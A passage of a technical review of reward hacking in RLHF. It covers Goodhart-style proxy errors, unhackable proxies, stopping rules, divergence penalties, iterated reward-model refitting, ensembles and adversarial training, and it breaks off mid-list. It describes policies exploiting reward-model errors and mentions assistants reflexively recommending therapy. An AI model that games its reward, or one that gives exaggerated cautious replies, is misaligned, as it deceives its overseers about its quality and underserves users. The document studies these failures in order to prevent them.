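The guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that error and true value are independent, but in practice they are not. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of an AI system that proposes research plans for human experts to rate. Complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are harder to rate, so large true values and large errors occur together. In other fields the best work is easier to check, as with formal proofs.

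If a reward model's errors are independent of the true value, selecting for a high score also never makes the expected true value worse than average. Independent errors with light tails cannot explain the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Independent errors with heavy tails could, and Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had them. But the open reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so they think it more likely that the errors depend on the true value. Optimising for high error may bring out features that make a response worse.

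Dependence between the error and the true value can do harm even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses within one standard deviation of the average, and zero for all others. As the threshold rises, nearly every response that passes comes from this middle group and has a large positive error, and the expected true value approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses near the top of the middle group need the smallest errors to pass. If every response had the noisy error, the expected true value would rise without limit. Repairing a proxy for only some responses can therefore make heavy optimisation less productive, as removing the error from the best and worst responses does here.

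El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where over-optimising a measure is useless from cases where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case, where the largest errors fall on the responses with the lowest true value. As the threshold m rises, the expected true value falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter when b = 3 and to an eighth when b = 4. In this example a lighter tail does more damage, so a developer cannot tell whether a proxy is safe by looking only at the tail of its errors.

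### Low training error and poor policies

A policy's regret is the true reward the best possible policy would earn minus the true reward this policy earns. A reward model's low error on its training data does not guarantee low regret for a policy trained on it. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues (2023) for reward models that are linear functions of a response's features. The fitted reward converges on the true one as comparisons accumulate, yet a policy trained on it can fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the fit succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses.

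*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that regret can be high even when the training loss is at its minimum. Its example has three states. The first gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds only some of the time. The second gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to the third, which gives a large positive reward and leads back to the first. The labels reflect the later rewards a state leads to as well as the reward in the state itself. The reward model that best fits these labels therefore gives the second state a high score, because it is next to the large reward. The policy that maximises this score stays in the second state for ever, earning −1 per step. If the large reward is 10 and the chance of leaving the first state is 10% per step, the best policy earns 0.75 per step on average. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the error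 is in the labels themselves.

### Proxies that nobody can exploit

A developer might want a proxy that is safe at any level of optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 and is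 worth 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for policies that may pick a strategy at random at the start and stick to it. Unless one reward is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must share a best and a worst policy with the true reward, and an agent can mix these two in any proportion. Suppose some other policy earns as much proxy reward as a mixture with 60% of the best policy, but only as much true reward as a mixture with 40%. Switching to it from a 50% mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two percentages agree for every policy,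 which makes the two rankings identical. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those close to deterministic.

For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so its possible policies do not form a finite set.

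Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some complicated policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even if training would be unlikely to find it. A hackable proxy may never cause a problem in practice. They conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, as both approaches below do.

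### A rule for when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to work out how much optimisation, if any, is safe. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's reward is a weighted sum over this list, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the difference between the proxy and true rewards can be measured as the angle between their directions. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

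Optimising a proxy reward is like following a bearing 40 degrees east of north when the goal is to go north. Across an open field, every step takes the walker further north. If he then meets a wall running 120 degrees clockwise from north, roughly east-south-east, walking along it still takes him slightly further along his bearing, but it also takes him south. In the space of policies, the walls are the limits on what any policy can do. Optimisation runs into them one after another, and each time the true reward may start to fall.

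The stopping rule divides the proxy reward gained per unit of distance by the most that could be gained per unit in open space. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, optimisation is safe while this ratio is at least sin θ. When θ is 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64. The walker's ratio along the wall is the cosine of 80 degrees, or 0.17, so he should stop when he reaches the wall. When θ is 10 degrees, the threshold is about 0.17, which allows much more optimisation.

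Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, with proxies at varying angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, the policies trained with the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the given angle of the proxy could start to fall, even though most of these rewards would still be rising.

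The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. They also suggest using the rule to detect when the developer needs more information about the true reward, so that the proxy is refined when its ambiguity starts to matter.

### Correlated proxies and the choice of penalty

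In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that a reasonable proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, journeys are shorter when average speed is higher. A policy optimised for speed blocks the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

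They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows far more slowly when a policy moves to outputs that were rare under the old one.

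The flawed response from the beginning of this section shows the difference. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the flawed response has an average true value. Then 1 − r² is about 0.0001. A policy that gives only that response has a χ² of about a million, so the second term is √(0.0001 × 1,000,000) = 10. This cancels the 10-point proxy gain, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of improvement. The same policy has a KL of only 13.8 nats, and a KL penalty with β = 0.5 is too small to rule it out.

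The weak point is the correlation r, because a developer who estimated it from 10,000 of the base policy's outputs would almost certainly miss the flawed response, find a perfect correlation and conclude that no penalty was necessary.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, which the usual RLHF penalty compares. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but for an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and optimisation without a penalty lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy, while a χ² penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 and training directly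 on the true reward gave −43.4.

Most of this improvement comes from applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. In the language-model experiment, where only the type of divergence could matter, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, the KL penalty 16.81 and the base policy 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent. In a pandemic simulation, the best KL penalty did better than the best χ² penalty. All these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

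### Where to measure the error

The stopping rule depends on the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and the penalty depends on the correlation between them. Estimates of either from the old policy's outputs can miss errors that appear under further optimisation. Developers should therefore measure the proxy's error on outputs from the next round of optimisation. They can do this by training a policy against the current proxy, having trusted judges score a sample of its outputs, and comparing the gain in the judges' scores with the gain in the proxy score.

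It helps to judge the trained policy's outputs before the exploit dominates them. In the flawed-response example, a policy trained at β = 1 gives that response about 2% of the time, so 200 judged outputs would include it about four times. A sample of 200 outputs from the starting policy would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of including it. A developer who plans to train at β = 1 could also find the error with a trial run at β = 0.5, where almost every output would contain it.

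A measurement of the proxy's errors goes out of date with each refit, because the new proxy has its highest errors elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeatedly collects comparisons between the behaviour of a reference policy and that of a policy optimised on the current proxy. Under its assumptions, regret stays bounded, and a policy optimised on the repaired proxy never has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

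## Refitting the reward model on the current policy's outputs

A developer who asks trusted judges to score the current policy's outputs can use the judgements both to measure the proxy's error and to train a new version of the reward model. This retraining is a refit, and a refit plus the optimisation that follows it is a round. Researchers call the repeated procedure iterated or online RLHF.

### One round, step by step

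Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop out as an algorithm. Each round has six steps:

1. Sample two responses from the current policy for each prompt in a set.
2. Ask judges which response in each pair is better.
3. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds. A developer can pool everything, keep a sample of fixed size, or use only the newest data.
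4. Train a new reward model on the result, starting from the same base model as before.
5. Choose the policy from which optimisation will start. It can be the supervised policy (the model before any reinforcement learning, trained only to imitate example answers), the policy from the last round, or a blend.
6. Optimise that policy against the new reward model. Its outputs supply the pairs for the next round.

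One round of refitting can largely correct the reward model's 10-point overrating of the flawed response from the previous section. After training at β = 1, this response makes up about 2% of the policy's outputs. If the developer collects 1,000 pairs from this policy, about 42 of them will compare the flawed response with an ordinary one. The two are equally good, so judges pick each about half the time, and the Bradley-Terry fit shrinks the 10-point lead to roughly zero, give or take 0.3 points. Optimisation had moved the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data, and the new comparisons extend that data to cover them.

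Refitting is less useful, though, once the policy produces almost nothing but the flawed response. At β = 0.5 that response makes up 99.8% of the outputs, so only about four pairs in 1,000 contain an ordinary response to compare it with. In nearly all the others, both responses are the same and the judgement carries no information. There is also a 1 in 16 chance that the flawed response wins all four useful comparisons, which would leave the error in place.

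Refitting also corrects overrated responses much more reliably than underrated ones. Optimisation makes the responses that the proxy overrates more common, so they turn up in the next round's pairs. Underrated responses become rarer and may never reach a judge. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. The dataset compares A with B a thousand times and A with C once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fit pushes C's score infinitely far above A's, and a policy that maximises the score will always choose C.

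A refit would soon expose that mistake, because the policy keeps producing C. If C is instead worth 1 and A is worth 0, C has a 27% chance of losing its only comparison, which would make its fitted score infinitely low. The policy would then stop writing C, and no number of refits on the policy's own outputs would bring it back. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) similarly warns that the policy may never try the best response if a developer relies on the policy's own randomness to find new ones.

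### Anthropic's online training

Anthropic used the loop in 2022 for an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the problem that led them to it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but the second later fell below the first, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the reward model it was trained against. They attributed this gap to a shortage of data about high-scoring responses.

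To fill the gap, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They called this "online" although they retrained from scratch in each round. They worried that reinforcement learning would narrow the range of responses and make the new data repetitive, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different stages of training and different rounds. The example with only four useful pairs in 1,000 shows why this is sensible.

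Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online model to an earlier one trained without the loop, but the online model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness only, training two policies with the same settings except for the reward model's data. One reward model was fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. The other was fitted to the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original data, best-of-n outputs and the online policies. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so new comparisons of better responses were more useful than an equal number of old ones. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the online policies' data, because the mixture also added best-of-n data.

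The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original data, 70% of those from best-of-n and 67% of those from the online policies. Bai and colleagues took the decline as an encouraging sign that the responses were now good enough to be hard to tell apart. The decline also means that the reward model was least accurate on the outputs closest to those it would score next. Even after the refits, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward models' predictions.

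The task given to the judges can also limit a refit. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question; for example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the training data. More comparisons of the same kind in that region would not have helped, because crowdworkers had been choosing the *more* harmful of two responses. Those choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but almost nothing about what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and hoped in future to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

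Few developers outside large companies can pay for new human judgements in every round. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an open recipe that replaces the human judges with a preference model trained on public datasets. Each refit then brings the proxy closer to the preference model, which has its own errors.

### What the scaling law predicts for k rounds

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), implies for repeated refits. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and refits the reward model before each. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round. They also assume that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from where it began. Each round then earns

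(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k) × (α − β log d + β log k)

and k such rounds earn k times as much:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refits add β d log k to the gold score. The curve is steepest at the start, so the policy improves most per unit of distance just after a refit, and frequent refits keep it on the steep part. The term in α does not change. Gao and colleagues attribute the losses from selecting for noise, the regressional variety of Goodhart's law, to this term, and their formula implies that refitting does not recover those losses.

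With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold score of 1.36. Four rounds of length 0.68 cover the same distance and reach a score of 3.24. With k rounds, the peak moves to k times its single-round distance. Its height also grows in proportion to k, because the score at the peak is still βd.

| Rounds | Gold score at d = 2.72 | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
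|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.44 | 30 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 118 | 5.44 |
| 8 | 4.18 | 21.7 | 473 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 7.62 | 272 | 74,000 | 136 |

The last row cannot be right, because gold scores are in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, and no response is 136 standard deviations better than average. The formula produces this number because it treats every round like the first, as if the policy never became harder to improve.

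Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because their law must break down below some minimum distance. They leave that distance to further research. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a limit on the gain from optimisation pressure, which gives a rough idea of it. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a policy at distance d cannot gain more than √2 × d. At d = 2.72 that is 3.84, and the formula predicts a larger gain for seven or more rounds. With these coefficients, the formula must be wrong for any round shorter than about d = 0.44, or 0.19 nats.

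The formula also predicts that refitting too late is useless. In this example, a single round's gold score falls back to zero at d = 7.4. A round of length 8 lowers the gold score by 0.32, and four such rounds lower it by 1.3.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds with each method, repeated nearly all of them with eight random seeds, and measured gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions.

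Refitting helped. In the first round the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and turned negative. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL, whichever method the researchers used to combine the data. For most of these methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest comparisons worked worst, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked slightly better. The effects of the amount and variety of data are hard to separate, because the pooled set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the last round while the others stayed at 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. That threshold may not apply to these models, but some of the advantage of pooling could come from having enough data.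 The amount of data cannot explain all of the improvement, since the fixed-size methods also did much better than in the first round. Combining the reward models from different rounds, for instance by averaging their scores, had no clear advantage over using the latest one when the proxies were small.

The choice of starting policy made a larger difference. Restarting from the supervised policy in every round was the most robust, and according to Wolf and colleagues it is also what Anthropic did. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. That policy overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version that used the same sampled data but restarted each time improved in every round.

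One reason is that prolonged optimisation makes a policy's outputs less varied, so the new reward model has little to select from. The flawed-response example suggests another reason, which is that a policy that has collapsed onto an exploit supplies few comparisons that could reveal the exploit. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Performance improved steadily, and more so with the larger proxies, but the method could not rescue runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting has a drawback too, because it discards what the policy had learned and may limit how much it can eventually improve.

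Every method still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. The researchers put the proxy's and the gold model's scores on the same scale and compared their distributions, not just their averages. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy reached high KL, most quickly in the first round. Refitting widened the range over which the proxy was reliable, but a policy could still move outside it.

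More rounds of refitting may not solve the problem either. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that stays the same when the developer optimises a policy against it and refits. Wolf and colleagues borrow a theorem from the study of predictions that alter what they predict. It guarantees steady convergence to such a reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. RLHF generally violates this condition. In the flawed-response example, raising the response's score from 10 to 14 points at β = 1 increases its share of the outputs from 2% to 55%.

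### Why the prediction and the experiment differ

The formula of Gao and colleagues adds up the gains from successive stretches of optimisation, so it applies only if each round starts where the last one ended. Of the options Wolf and colleagues tried, starting each round this way did worst.

The most doubtful assumption is that the coefficients α and β stay constant. As a policy loses variety, it should gain less from each further nat of KL, which would lower α. Meanwhile, refitting trains the reward model on more relevant data, which should lower β. These changes affect the score in opposite directions and may not cancel.

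The distances moved in each round may not simply add together either. If a refit removes an exploit, the next round partly undoes the last, and the policy ends up closer to its starting point than the formula gives. If four rounds each moved the policy 0.68 at right angles to the others, it would end at d = 1.36 instead of 2.72.

Refits also help only if each round ends well before the gold score falls back to zero, a condition the derivation leaves implicit. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, each round ran for a fixed number of steps, and the first was long enough for the gold score to turn negative. The formula predicts that continuing after rounds that long will multiply the losses. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the formula's predictions for short rounds, though it does show the danger of long ones.

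If each round instead restarts from the supervised policy, it optimises over the same range again with a better reward model, and the benefit comes from a smaller β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak of a single round from 1.36 to 1.79. If each additional batch of data lowers β by less than the one before, the gains will flatten, as they did in the experiment.

How much of this carries over to large models is uncertain. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual argument for such experiments, that a small proxy imitating a larger gold model resembles a large proxy imitating human judgement, which is more complex still. The resemblance is plausible for the proxy, but the experiment leaves out label error, and a policy of 410 million parameters may miss exploits that a frontier model would find.

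Proxy size also changed how some of the methods compared. Combining several reward models gained much more from the larger proxies and came close to matching pooling data by the fourth round. The plateau after three rounds may also depend on model size and on having only 1,000 comparisons per round. The advice to pool data and restart is better supported, since it held at both proxy sizes, and Anthropic's version of the loop produced gains with human judges and a 52-billion-parameter model.

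### Refitting after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use much shorter rounds in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, refitting the reward model after every 64 judgements. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 responses and a judge compares two of them. The reward model takes a small training step on the judge's choices, then the policy takes a small step against the updated reward model. Neither model restarts from scratch between batches. The policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the judge is a simulator built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

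They compared this with two slower schedules. Offline RLHF collects all its judgements on the starting policy's outputs and fits one reward model. Periodic RLHF refits after every 25,600 judgements, pooling the data and restarting both models, much like the scheme that Wolf and colleagues found most robust. Both periodic and batch-by-batch refitting did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues also report that periodic refitting improves as the interval shrinks, which is the direction Gao and colleagues predicted, but each additional refit from scratch requires more computation.

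Even with short rounds, earlier batch-by-batch methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse and keeping an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both left the policy worse than it could have been. Asghari and colleagues instead changed the policy update. Normally, if the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the update gives the preferred response a weight of 0.2, making it more likely, and the other a weight of −0.2, making it less likely. They add a small positive constant to both weights, so that the updates slightly favour the responses the policy is already writing. Because the constant is unrelated to the reward model's accuracy, the collapse may have come more from unstable training than from exploitation of the proxy.

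Their best method also chooses which responses to show the judge. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates which response would win a comparison, and picks the pair on which the estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." This partly fixes the problem of underrated responses, because the judge can still see a response with a low but uncertain score, provided the policy writes it among the 16 candidates.

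With fewer than 20,000 judgements, the method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The simulator both supplied the training judgements and scored the final policies, so the tenfold saving assumes a judge who makes no mistakes about the true objective. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with a million judgements matching a billion used offline. They fitted a curve to each method's results and extended the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data, which is too far to rely on.

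### Training both models together without new judgements

Several recent methods update the reward model during training without asking judges to label the new outputs. They differ mainly in where the new labels come from, and this largely determines which errors they can correct.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the reward model label the policy's responses itself. They add a second output to the reward model that estimates the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score clearly above this estimate count as good, and those clearly below it count as bad. The method discards the rest, using a threshold that loosens as training goes on. It trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart, then trains the policy on the updated scores.

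Average accuracy across six standard tests of reward models rose only slightly, from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. Extra training on a fixed set of old preference data had already brought it to 76.4%. When the researchers froze the policy, so that its outputs no longer changed, the results were 76.4% and 76.5%. Following the policy's changing outputs therefore added 0.3 to 0.8 points. The method is also delicate, since accuracy dropped to about 69% when the researchers replaced the learned estimate with the plain average of each group's scores.

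The effect on policies was somewhat larger. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following with an AI judge, ordinary reinforcement learning gave the stronger policy a win rate of 51.7% after correcting for length. Joint training raised this to 53.3%, and training a fresh policy against the finished reward model raised it to 54.2%, which is further evidence for restarting. Wang and colleagues used only models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and no human judges, and they name both as limitations.

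A more basic weakness of self-labelling is that a confidently wrong reward model gives itself confidently wrong labels. When the flawed response makes up 2% of the policy's outputs, it scores 10 against an average of about 0.2, so the method would label it as good. It would add only about 0.00006 to the reward model's loss, and training would barely correct the error. Wang and colleagues prove that optimising the policy produces useful training examples, but the proof assumes that the reward model's loss responds when the policy finds the model's errors, and here it barely does. The 42 comparisons by outside judges would have removed the error.

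Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model the policy's hidden states as extra input instead of new labels. These are the internal activations behind each response, and they change as the policy trains. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised the stronger policy's win rate only from 51.7% to 52.0% on AlpacaEval 2, but from 30.2% to 32.6% on a harder set of instructions.

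When a rule can check the answer, new labels are easy to produce and do not depend on the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together on such problems. It relies on the rule being highly precise, meaning that an answer the rule accepts is very likely correct. The paper reports that adjusting the reward model during training reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy writes critiques, and a separate model scores them. At each training step, the scoring model first updates on one part of the data to keep up with how the policy now writes, then scores the rest.

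Methods designed for checkable answers can do badly on other tasks. PRIME alternates between training a policy and a reward model on verifiable outcomes. When Wang and colleagues applied it to open-ended instructions, the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 50.0% before any reinforcement learning to 43.4%.

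## Making the reward model harder to exploit between refits

Between refits, the reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps searching for responses that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is harder to exploit needs fewer refits and therefore fewer new judgements. Researchers have tried to make reward models harder to exploit by scoring each response with several of them, adding deliberately misleading responses to the training data, and editing the parameters of a finished reward model.

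### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that a developer trains for the same job and consults together. If its members give a response similar scores, they have probably learned something real about it from the data. If their scores differ widely, at least some of them are wrong, and the response is probably unlike those in the training data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores into a single reward:

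- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the flawed response from the earlier examples, which is worth 0, gets 10 points from one member of a five-member ensemble and 0 from the other four. The mean score is 2, which is still too high, but the lowest score is 0, which is correct. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 16 = −6, and the policy learns to avoid the response. Using the mean only postpones the problem, because with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, a 2-point error distorts the policy as much as a 10-point error does at β = 0.5.

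Cautious scoring can also steer the policy away from good responses. Suppose a response is worth 3 points, and four ensemble members score it correctly while the fifth gives it −7. Both the worst-case and the uncertainty-weighted scores are then −7, so the policy stops producing the response because of one member's error. Refitting is unlikely to bring it back, as with other underrated responses.

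Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They applied best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never started to fall under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

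Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Ensembles still helped when the proxy was about as large as the policy, so they provide a benefit that a bigger reward model does not.

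### Errors that the members share

In these experiments, all five members started from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Such an ensemble can expose errors that depend on the seed, but an error from the pretrained model or the labels appears in every member, so the scores agree and the variance penalty is zero.

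Reward models often share errors when they are built on the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used one reward model to pick the best of n responses and had other reward models score the winners. Those built on the same pretrained model as the first also overrated the winners, while those built on a separately pretrained model gave them significantly lower scores. The researchers conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

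The regression formula shows how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance s and an independent part with variance e. Averaging k members leaves an error variance of s + e/k. If the true value and a single member's error both have variance 1, half of any apparent gain is real. Averaging five members with independent errors raises the real share to 83%. If half of the error variance is shared, five members raise it only to 62.5%, and no number of members can raise it above 67%. Adding a second pretrained model may therefore help more than adding many seeds.

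Ensembles also take a lot of memory and compute, because the developer has to store every member and run each one on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this overhead as the reason to look for a lighter uncertainty estimate that works with any trained reward model.

Weight averaging, used in the 2024 method WARM (weight-averaged reward models), is another way to save computation. The developer trains several reward models and averages their parameters into a single network. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists WARM among the ensemble methods that slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Averaging parameters normally makes sense only for networks that started from the same pretrained model, so the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found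 remain. If the members' parameters are close together, the averaged network scores a response at roughly the mean of their scores, so it is little more cautious than taking that mean. With only one network, the developer also cannot measure disagreement between models.

Disagreement between reward models does not always indicate low quality. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from a gold model and compared their disagreement with the gold scores. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary responses from the starting policy, and −0.70 among responses that an adversary had produced to provoke disagreement. A variance penalty thus mostly adds noise early in training, and becomes useful once the policy produces responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

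### Choosing what to label

A developer can also use disagreement to choose which responses to show the judges. The batch-by-batch method of Asghari and colleagues picks its pairs this way, and the Bradley-Terry probabilities show why this saves labels.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives response A a 50% chance of beating response B. The judge's choice then gives no information about which members are more accurate, because they all make the same prediction. Now suppose half of the members give A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The average is still 50%, but the judge's choice will be strong evidence against one half of the ensemble. The expected information from a judgement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 nats in the first case and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats in the second, about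 half of the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

Selecting pairs this way helps most when the policy has nearly collapsed onto an exploit. In the flawed-response example at β = 0.5, only about four random pairs in 1,000 compare the flawed response with an ordinary one. If the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt instead of two, at least one ordinary response appears for about 32 prompts in 1,000. Every member gives two copies of the flawed response the same score, so the members never disagree about such a pair, and the rule will choose the mixed pair if they disagree about it at all. The judges see about eight times as many useful comparisons for the same number of judgements, but this requires generating and scoring more text.

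Like the variance penalty, the rule misses errors that all the members share. If every member overrates the flawed response by exactly 10 points, the members agree on the mixed pairs, and the judges see those pairs only by chance. A sensible developer would also send the judges some randomly chosen pairs.

### Training against an adversary

An ensemble reacts to an exploit only once the policy has found it. Adversarial training uses a second policy to look for exploits in advance, so that the developer can add them to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, call their version Adv-RM. One round goes as follows:

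1. Take the reward model to be attacked, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂, and put their scores on the same scale.
2. Train an adversary by reinforcement learning to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low.
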